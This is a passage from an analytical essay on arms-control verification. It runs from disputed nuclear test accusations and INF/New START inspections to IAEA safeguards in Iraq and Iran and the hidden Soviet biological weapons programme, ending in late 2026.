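On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries and accused Russia and China of testing in secret. The State Department had reported since 2019 that Russia had conducted experiments with some nuclear yield, though in 2020 it said it did not know how many, if any, had taken place the previous year.

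Part of this dispute concerns what counts as a test. The United States holds that the treaty bans any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The CTBTO's Group of Eminent Persons (2019) stated that all signatories share this "zero-yield" understanding. But the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and a National Academies of Sciences study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that Russia and China may consider some very small experiments permissible.

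The charge against China became specific on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that China had conducted explosive tests and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, muffling the explosions to hide them. He gave one date, 22 June 2020. In the same speech he quoted Iklé on the need for consequences when a violation is discovered.

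The CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February a second American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of about 2.75. The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that it had recorded two very small events at that time, twelve seconds apart. It said that they were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which it can identify a nuclear test. This was compatible with its first statement but much less reassuring, because it also said that it could not determine the cause of the events from these data alone.

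*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. NORSAR found strong compressional waves compared with shear waves, as an explosion would produce, but small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, and it had only one good station to rely on.

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of part of the Chinese test site from March and late June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that the site is large and that an underground test might leave no visible trace.

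The small magnitude neither confirms nor rules out the American account of yields in the hundreds of tonnes. By the Semipalatinsk formula, which seismologists derived from much larger tests, 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of only about five tonnes. If that estimate is right, the American account would require very effective muffling. The National Academies warned in 2012 that a government attempting this would have trouble knowing how much muffling it would get.

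More sensitive analysis can add to the uncertainty. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the network's data for the surrounding region from 21 to 23 June. He compared new signals with the recorded shapes of earlier ones, a method that can detect much weaker events. The official catalogue listed one event for those days, and his automatic search found thirty. Two thirds of them fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested mining and other industry. Somebody has to explain each additional event, so better detection can also produce more false alarms.

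Nobody outside governments can currently show whether the charge is true. American intelligence agencies may have unreleased evidence, and Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that recent American experiments with conventional explosives may have improved their understanding of the 2020 signal. But Washington was wrong about Soviet tests in the 1980s, and it made the new charge, which China called a pretext, while defending its own plans to test.

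By the end of 2026 the dispute had not led to an open nuclear test. DiNanno told senators in March that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. The United States would need an estimated 24 to 36 months to prepare an underground explosion. Trevithick's (2026) *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* describes a conventional blast meant to help the country recognise muffled tests. A Russian envoy has urged all nuclear powers to keep strictly to their moratoria but would not rule out a return to testing, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*.

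### Legal force and visibility

Legal force does not predict compliance well in these cases. The non-binding pause of 1958 lasted less than three years, while the non-binding pauses of the 1990s have lasted thirty years or more, apart from the disputed small tests. Moscow and Washington kept to the 150-kiloton limit for fourteen years without ratifying the treaty that set it. American reports now use "compliance" for binding duties and "adherence" for political pledges, but countries have not behaved in obviously different ways under the two.

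States seem less likely to cheat secretly when a test would be easy to detect. Nobody has shown that a party to the 1963 treaty secretly tested above ground, that either superpower deliberately exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, or that a signatory of the 1996 treaty has since set off an explosion large enough for the monitoring network to identify. The accusations that remain open all concern smaller explosions. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators can neither prove nor dismiss a charge when signals are faint, so unresolved accusations would mostly involve small explosions even if every state complied.

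Monitoring also does not stop a government from testing openly, as the Soviet Union did in 1961 and North Korea did later. The expected benefit of testing probably matters at least as much as monitoring. The United States had conducted 1,054 tests by 1992 and could afford the computers and laboratory experiments that replaced them, whereas North Korea had no earlier tests to draw on. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that a return to testing would mainly help Russia and China catch up. A government in the US position needs little monitoring to keep its promise.

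Ratification could still make on-site inspections available, which better seismometers cannot do, because the 1996 treaty provides for them only once it is in force. The United States, China and Russia are among the states whose missing ratifications keep it out of force, so none of them can demand the inspection that might settle what happened in June 2020.

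## Inspections by invitation: the INF, START and New START treaties

The INF Treaty was the first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to allow intrusive inspections. Between 1988 and 2001, American and Soviet (later Russian) officers visited each other's missile sites hundreds of times. START and New START, which limited long-range weapons, also allowed intrusive inspections. By contrast, nobody can demand an inspection of the Chinese test site.

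The INF ban stayed in force for 18 years after its inspections ended, and the New START caps for almost six years after theirs. During those periods, the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF ban but found no large breach of the New START caps.

### Short-notice visits and a factory gate

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. The two governments first exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and support sites. Inspectors visited the sites to check these declarations, watched crews destroy the missiles and confirmed that the bases had closed. After that, each side could make short-notice visits to listed sites, up to 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

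INF inspections were most frequent at the start. A Soviet official, quoted in a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, counted 108 American inspections in the first six weeks, more than two a day. By then, Soviet teams had visited 26 of the 31 sites in the United States and Western Europe. A later tally on the same site lists 452 American inspections and 270 visits by foreign teams. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, and the cover of *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows officers from both sides signing the report on that missile.

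Each side also kept resident inspectors outside one factory in the other country to check whatever came out. The Americans were at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and the Soviets were at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25 left the plant in large canisters on special railway cars, so a banned missile might have left the same way. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, American negotiators pressed particularly hard for these permanent posts.

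### Counting neutrons

An SS-25 in its canister looked much like an SS-20. Opening the nose would have identified it, but would also have shown American inspectors the front end of a modern Soviet missile. Inspectors could measure a difference from outside, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

Plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off neutrons, and many of them pass through a missile canister. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a portable instrument to count them. An agreement by START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission specifies two detectors filled with helium-3 gas and surrounded by polyethylene, with a counting time of about 150 seconds. The polyethylene slows the neutrons, which otherwise move too fast for the gas to absorb many of them. When a helium-3 nucleus absorbs a slow neutron, it breaks into charged particles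 that produce an electrical pulse, and the instrument counts these pulses.

Suppose one warhead produces 400 pulses in the counting time and three produce 1,200. The random error in each count is roughly its square root, about 20 for one warhead and 35 for three, so inspectors could hardly confuse the two.

Inspectors can learn little about a warhead's design from the count. A small amount of plutonium close to the detector can give the same count as a larger amount further away or behind thicker material, and the detector does not record the energies of gamma rays, which would give more information about the contents. This protects the host, but it also means that inspectors cannot use the detector to prove that a warhead is genuine. The INF inspectors did not need such proof, because they only had to tell a banned missile from a permitted one.

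START and New START used the same measurement for a different purpose. When one side declared an object on a missile or bomber non-nuclear, inspectors could check that it gave off no unusual number of neutrons, according to Sandia Lab News. Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an annex to START, the visiting side had to hand over a sample of each item for inspection or purchase before using the equipment for the first time. Host engineers could presumably confirm that it only counted neutrons. A device this simple makes it easy to achieve what Vaynman calls "demonstrable control."

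### Declarations and spot checks

START was in force from 1994 to 2009 and cut the number of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by nearly half. Woolf describes its monitoring as a set of overlapping rules, under which the two sides exchanged data, notified each other of changes, shared the signals from missile flight tests, kept restricted weapons in specified places and admitted inspectors. In the Senate debate on its less burdensome successor, New START, some critics worried that the United States would learn too little from the monitoring, and others that Russia would learn too much.

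New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. According to the Quincy Institute, the treaty provided for 18 inspections a year and hundreds of notifications. Each side could therefore carry out about 160 inspections in the nine years before the pandemic. Twice a year, each side also declared its total number of warheads and how many were at each missile and submarine base.

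Under New START, up to ten inspections a year began with the host declaring the number of warheads on every missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The declaration was essential because New START, unlike START, did not limit the number of warheads on an individual missile. Finding five warheads on a missile that the host had just declared to carry four was strong evidence of cheating, although carrying five was not in itself a violation.

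If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner declared, ten independent random picks a year would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one of them. Over two years, the chance would be about 88 per cent.

### The 9M729 dispute

The last INF inspections took place in May 2001. From then on, each government relied on its own satellites, radars and other intelligence to check that the other was keeping the ban on land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

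American officials told reporters in early 2014 that Russia had begun flight tests of a banned cruise missile as early as 2008. According to Podvig and Woolf, Washington first raised the matter in diplomatic meetings in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014, when President Obama also wrote to President Putin about it. The treaty's commission did not hold a formal meeting on the charge until late 2016, and the United States did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017.

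American intelligence explained the alleged violation in November 2018. The INF Treaty let both countries test sea-launched and air-launched cruise missiles from a fixed launcher on land, even at banned ranges. The United States believed that Russia had fired the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then tested the same missile at shorter range from the mobile launcher it was meant for. Each test could look legal on its own, and the two together amounted to a violation only if they used the same missile.

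Russia denied testing any land-based missile at a forbidden range and said the United States had supplied no evidence. It apparently insisted that the missile fired from the fixed launcher was a different one. It also accused the United States of violations of its own, including using banned types of missile as targets in missile defence tests, arming drones, and installing land-based launchers that could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia had made the first two complaints as early as 2000 and 2001, long before the 9M729 dispute. The United States rejected all three.

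In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty. It gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

### Would inspectors have prevented it?

Russia seems to have used a gap in the monitoring, since the alleged tests came after inspections had ended and the United States did not raise them with Russia until 2013. Russia also seems to have disguised the programme by using the treaty's exception for sea-launched and air-launched missiles. If it had wanted the 9M729 regardless of the consequences, it could have left the treaty openly, as the United States later did. The Russian government probably valued secrecy, because it would have given Russia the missile while the treaty still bound the United States.

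However, there are good reasons to doubt that a longer inspection period would have stopped Russia. Podvig and Woolf point out that the negotiators designed the procedures to eliminate the missiles of the 1980s, not to check the features of new ones, and defined a cruise missile's range vaguely. The exception for sea-launched and air-launched missiles dated from 1987, so Russia could have used it while inspectors were still visiting.

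The United States detected Russia's 9M729 missile without inspectors. Russia had already expressed reservations about the INF Treaty, and it went on to deploy the missile after the United States accused it of a violation. Russia seems to have been prepared to accept the complaints, rather than expecting to escape notice.

The gap probably influenced how Russia went about the violation more than whether it wanted the missile. Inspections might have done more to settle the facts afterwards. American intelligence on the 9M729 was apparently convincing, but Washington shared it only with some NATO allies and never released it to Russia or the public, so the two governments never agreed on what had happened. At Krasnoyarsk they had at least argued about the same visible building. A joint examination of the missile and its launcher could have produced evidence that both sides had collected, but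 only if Russia had opened the missile to inspection.

### New START without inspectors

The United States and Russia agreed to suspend New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022. According to TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, Moscow refused because sanctions had made it impossible for its own inspectors to work in the United States. They could not fly there, had trouble getting transit visas and could not pay for services. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, says only that Russia rebuffed the American efforts.

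In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications but promised to stay within the caps. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return. That June, the two governments still agreed to keep notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises.

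If inspections had been the main restraint on Russia, it should have started adding warheads once they stopped, and it had room to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to those on its submarines without building new missiles.

Russia does not seem to have exceeded New START's limits by much. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It estimated that Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. U.S. officials could not certify compliance, but they did not consider the violations a threat to national security. The department's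 last report before the treaty expired, released in January 2026, again estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the caps, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026).

The doubt about Russia's compliance came partly from how close it was to the limit of 1,550 warheads. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549. Satellites and other intelligence could probably have confirmed that a country with 1,200 warheads was complying, but they could not distinguish 1,549 from 1,560. State Department officials conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty about 2024, but called them "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance.

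Inspection models predict more cheating when detection becomes less likely, so slight cheating after 2023 would also fit them. Nobody can tell from public evidence whether it happened. The loss of inspections clearly reduced what Washington knew about Russian warheads, but whether it changed what Russia did with them is much less clear.

Russia was willing to break the INF Treaty but held back under New START, partly because the INF Treaty was a complete ban, which creates a greater temptation to cheat than a cap like New START's.

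The United States could also have responded quickly to a large Russian build-up. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers, and that the hundreds stored at bomber bases could be loaded within days or weeks. Adding warheads to submarines would take months, and adding them to land-based missiles would take longer. Such a build-up would have been Iklé's restorative response, and Russian planners knew it was possible. Both countries had also designed their modernisation programmes on the assumption that the caps would hold, so exceeding them would have meant changing plans during a war in Ukraine.

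Three years is a short test, though. Russia's alleged INF tests began about seven years after the inspectors left, and Russia might have decided differently if New START had run for another decade without inspections.

### Russia's complaint about converted launchers

Russia also doubted American compliance. To meet the New START caps, the United States converted some of its launchers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. In February 2018, when the caps took effect, the Russian foreign ministry said it could not confirm the conversion of 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers. The United States maintained that it had met its obligations.

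American plans since then have given the complaint some support. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States could reopen the four converted tubes on each of its missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for this, to be spent after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired. The work would take several months or even years and faces strong internal opposition. At eight warheads per missile, the 56 converted tubes could hold up to 448 warheads.

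This shows that the conversions were reversible, but not that the United States violated the treaty while it was in force. A single inspection of a disabled tube would not have established that the conversions were reversible, because inspectors can confirm what a launcher is today but not how fast its owner could change it back.

### After February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer included no inspections. President Trump told reporters it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. On 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry said both countries were now "fundamentally free to choose their next steps".

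Trump called for a new and better treaty instead (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). A Kremlin spokesman confirmed reports that American and Russian officials had discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi, but American officials did not. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Six days later a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

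For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Only a Russian pledge remained, and it depended on American numbers that Russia could no longer inspect. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiating team for New START, urged senators to accept Putin's offer, warning that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States. Other former officials told the same committee that the treaty had covered neither China nor Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and that keeping its limits would not fix this.

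Washington insisted that China, which had more than 600 warheads, join talks about limits, but China refused to do so until the two larger powers had made cuts. By August Washington and Moscow had no dialogue on the subject and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November Russia and its allies formally expressed regret that nobody had put Russia's offer into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

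Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect negotiations soon, according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

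Washington and Moscow still carry out several Cold War measures for reducing the risk of accidental war, including advance notice of missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China could each voluntarily keep to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could accept this more easily than a warhead limit, because it is unlikely to reach 700 even if it loads every launcher it has.

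On 5 December Lavrov told a forum in Doha that he did not think returning to the expired treaties would be useful, the Russian news agency Interfax reported in *Лавров не считает, что возвращение к старым договорам по контролю над вооружениями*. He said that any new talks would have to take account of British and French weapons, and that Washington did not want this.

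## Concealed programmes: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Soviet biological weapons

Inspectors under the INF and START treaties mostly visited places their hosts had listed, to look at weapons that were hard to mistake for anything else. A government can also hide forbidden work inside something legal, such as a research reactor or a vaccine plant. When such a programme survives for years, either outsiders noticed it and did little, or they failed to notice it, which is the only case where better monitoring can help.

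### Germany after 1919

The Versailles treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. From 1920, Allied inspectors in Germany supervised the destruction of most of its heavy weapons, but also reported hidden arms and constant obstruction. In the mid-1920s the German army began training pilots secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where no Allied inspector could go.

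In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and the scandal helped bring down the government. That month the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors, who left in January 1927. By then, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty, and Germany had learned to exploit their disagreements. In the 1930s Britain and France agreed more often, but mostly to do nothing. The threat of occupation had been the most effective sanction in the short term, though it may have deepened German resentment. Better detection would hardly have changed the Allies' failure to enforce the treaty.

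### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Nuclear material can fuel a power station or a bomb, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These checks, known as safeguards, work like a financial audit. Each government declares its material and reports every movement. Inspectors then count containers, weigh some of them and take samples.

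If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships out 480, it should have 1,020 left. If inspectors find 1,017, the missing 3 kilograms may be theft or measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope U-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurement error at a small laboratory is far below those amounts, but at a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

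Inspectors therefore also watch the routes by which material could leave. They seal containers and install cameras in tamper-resistant housings. The IAEA has counted more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

### Iraq before 1991

Safeguards of this kind could detect a government that stole from its declared stock. Iraq mostly worked with uranium that it had never declared.

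Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year to check the reactor fuel. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha and at several other sites, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb. One of their methods for enriching uranium used calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets. The United States had built calutrons in the 1940s and then largely abandoned them, so few analysts were looking for them.

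Unilateral monitoring did no better. When the American air campaign began in January 1991, its target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers identified more than twenty. A defector helped direct them. In June 1991 one team photographed lorries carrying calutron parts while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Iraq's programme fits the pattern of displacement, but safeguards were only part of the reason Iraq hid its work. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, and Iraq expanded its secret enrichment work afterwards. A government that expects air strikes has a reason to hide its programme even if nobody inspects it.

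The declared material was not entirely safe either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract bomb material from its safeguarded reactor fuel within months. Inspectors counted the fuel that November and found all of it present, because Iraq had not yet removed it. Iraq might have finished the work between two inspections if the Gulf War had not stopped it.

### Repairing the safeguards

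The IAEA made three main changes in the 1990s.

The IAEA asked governments to announce new plants earlier. The old rule required them to submit design information about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant was nearly complete. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the revised rule applies as soon as a government decides to build.

The IAEA began environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a uranium particle shows how highly enriched it is, sometimes years after the equipment has gone. In 1992 such samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, although it had declared doing so only once. The IAEA asked to visit two more sites, and in March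 1993 North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Sampling had detected the discrepancy within months, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

In 1997 the IAEA also approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. Governments that accept it declare much more, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

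Giving inspectors access to sites where a state had not declared nuclear material was a sensible response to Iraq, but the governments with most to hide could refuse the Additional Protocol that provides it. Libya had no Additional Protocol in force when it bought enrichment equipment on the black market, and neither did Syria when it built a secret reactor. Intelligence agencies exposed the Libyan purchases in 2003. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, and only afterwards did IAEA inspectors find uranium particles at the site.

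Sensitive sampling can also produce misleading alarms. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had declared no such material. Iran blamed contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and the IAEA later judged that most of the evidence supported this explanation.

### Iraq after 1991

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA were to check that it did. Iraq hid a good deal at first, and until 1995 it denied having produced biological weapons. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not prove later that they were gone. UN inspectors demolished its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, in 1996. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded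 that Iraq had no significant stocks of banned weapons and had already stopped its production programmes.

Iraq still obstructed inspections because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, its rulers feared that the United States would use inspections to overthrow them. They had reason to fear this. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's security services. The units that guarded Saddam had also hidden weapons documents, so inspectors searching for them kept arriving at his guards' offices.

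Most observers took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. Suppose one of them in 1998 put the probability that Iraq was hiding weapons at 50 per cent, and thought a guilty government would obstruct 95 per cent of the time. If an innocent government would do so only 10 per cent of the time, obstruction raises the probability of guilt to about 90 per cent. If an innocent government would obstruct 80 per cent of the time because it feared a coup, the probability rises only to about 54 per cent.

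The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. The National Institute for Public Policy found the strikes counterproductive. After returning, inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The head of the new UN commission stressed gaps in Iraq's cooperation, while the IAEA's director general stressed how much Iraq had complied. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003.

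Most of Iraq's weapons were gone long before the war. Inspections and sanctions had done much to disarm the country, but they had not convinced the governments that mattered most, and the war settled those doubts. The National Institute for Public Policy nonetheless counts Iraq as a case in which only war resolved the violations.

### Iran under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The deal allowed it to enrich uranium up to 3.67 per cent U-235, which is enough for power stations, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to give inspectors daily access to its enrichment plant at Natanz.

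A new instrument made the enrichment limit much easier to check. Inspectors had been sending samples of uranium gas to laboratories in Austria, which could take three weeks or more. The IAEA then attached a monitor to the pipes. A crystal detects gamma rays from U-235 to measure how much of it the pipe contains, and pressure and temperature sensors give the total quantity of uranium. The monitor divides the first figure by the second to calculate the enrichment level continuously. Seals and special paint reveal any tampering. The host knows in advance what the device measures, which is the kind of demonstrable control that Vaynman wants from a monitoring tool.

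World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation* reports that by March 2018 inspectors were spending a combined 3,000 days a year in Iran, an average of about eight inspectors a day. They had installed some 2,000 seals and made more than 60 visits under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told its board that Iran was keeping its commitments.

Two months later President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal for another year. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran abandoned its commitments step by step from 8 May 2019. Monitoring had not weakened. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, counted 432 inspections in 2019, more than in any earlier year.

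Iran's breaches after the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal are unusually clear evidence about what had sustained compliance, because the reward changed while the monitoring stayed much the same. Once the benefits of a deal shrink, a state has little to lose by violating it, even if detection is certain. Iran did not try to hide the breaches, which it presented as a reply to the withdrawal. Inspectors may still have influenced how Iran violated the deal, since secret enrichment at a plant with continuous monitors would have been nearly impossible.

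Iran then began to reduce the monitoring too. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its workshops for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, to inspectors. In April 2022 the IAEA installed cameras at a new workshop, but *UN Watchdog Installs New Cameras At Iran Centrifuge Workshop* (Gambrell, 2022) reported that Iran was withholding their recordings. Two months later Iran removed all the surveillance equipment installed for the deal. The IAEA says it can never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made after that, so nobody outside Iran can rule out a secret store of them.

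Inspectors could still enter Iran's declared enrichment plants, and on 10 and 11 June 2025 they visited Fordow and the pilot plant at Natanz. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it.

Iran had still not credibly explained signs of undeclared nuclear material that inspectors had found earlier at several undeclared places. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in non-compliance. Iran announced the same day that it would establish another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the visit never took place. A year later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

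### Iran after the strikes

The United States joined the attacks on 22 June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three operating enrichment plants and ended the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement reached in Cairo in September was supposed to bring inspectors back, but Iran cancelled it in November.

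Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). By December 2026 they had not seen Iran's stock for almost eighteen months. Before the strikes, inspectors knew the location and weight of nearly all of it. If enriched further, the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to The Yeshiva World's *UN Nuclear Agency Boss Says Inspectors Will Visit Iran's Nuclear Sites*.

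Commercial satellite images have filled little of the gap. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. It asked to visit, and Iran refused. The images were much more useful for seeing the damage, including wrecked entrance buildings at Natanz, after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

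Iran says that it cannot admit inspectors because their findings might guide the next attack. In a statement reported in Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), Iran pointed out that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The 2025 strikes hit seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, but the locations of the main plants had been public for years, so the strikes do not show that inspectors supplied the targets. However, an inspection that found the missing uranium would reveal its location to an attacker, and Iran was still at war with one of the governments demanding the inspection. Iran may also want to keep the option of building a bomb, and its refusal is consistent with either motive.

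The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The board put off reporting Iran at successive meetings for more than a year, hoping that Iran would cooperate, according to the joint Western statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, the first such referral of the country in twenty years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

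In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in which Iran agreed to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. By November the talks were deadlocked, and the only recent inspection had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

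### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing or storing biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same germ can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The convention created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

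The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and many officials thought them of little military use, so the lack of verification seemed tolerable. Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union was expanding its own programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, later said that the whole programme had employed up to 60,000 people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

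Outsiders had a strong early clue to the Soviet programme. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The US government raised the outbreak publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. Researchers did not reach the city until the 1990s, when they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

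The decisive evidence of the Soviet programme came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute. He went to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly to protect him and the arms talks under way. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop.

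So the Soviet case combines about fifteen years of failing to establish the facts with a cautious response once the facts were clear.

### Would inspectors have caught it?

The best evidence that inspections would have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from January 1991, when British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts had months to prepare, controlled the route and denied everything. The visitors still saw production capacity far beyond any civilian need and chambers for testing clouds of germs. Participants later said that one steel chamber had dents in its walls, which the hosts attributed to workmen's hammers. The visitors left convinced that the programme existed.

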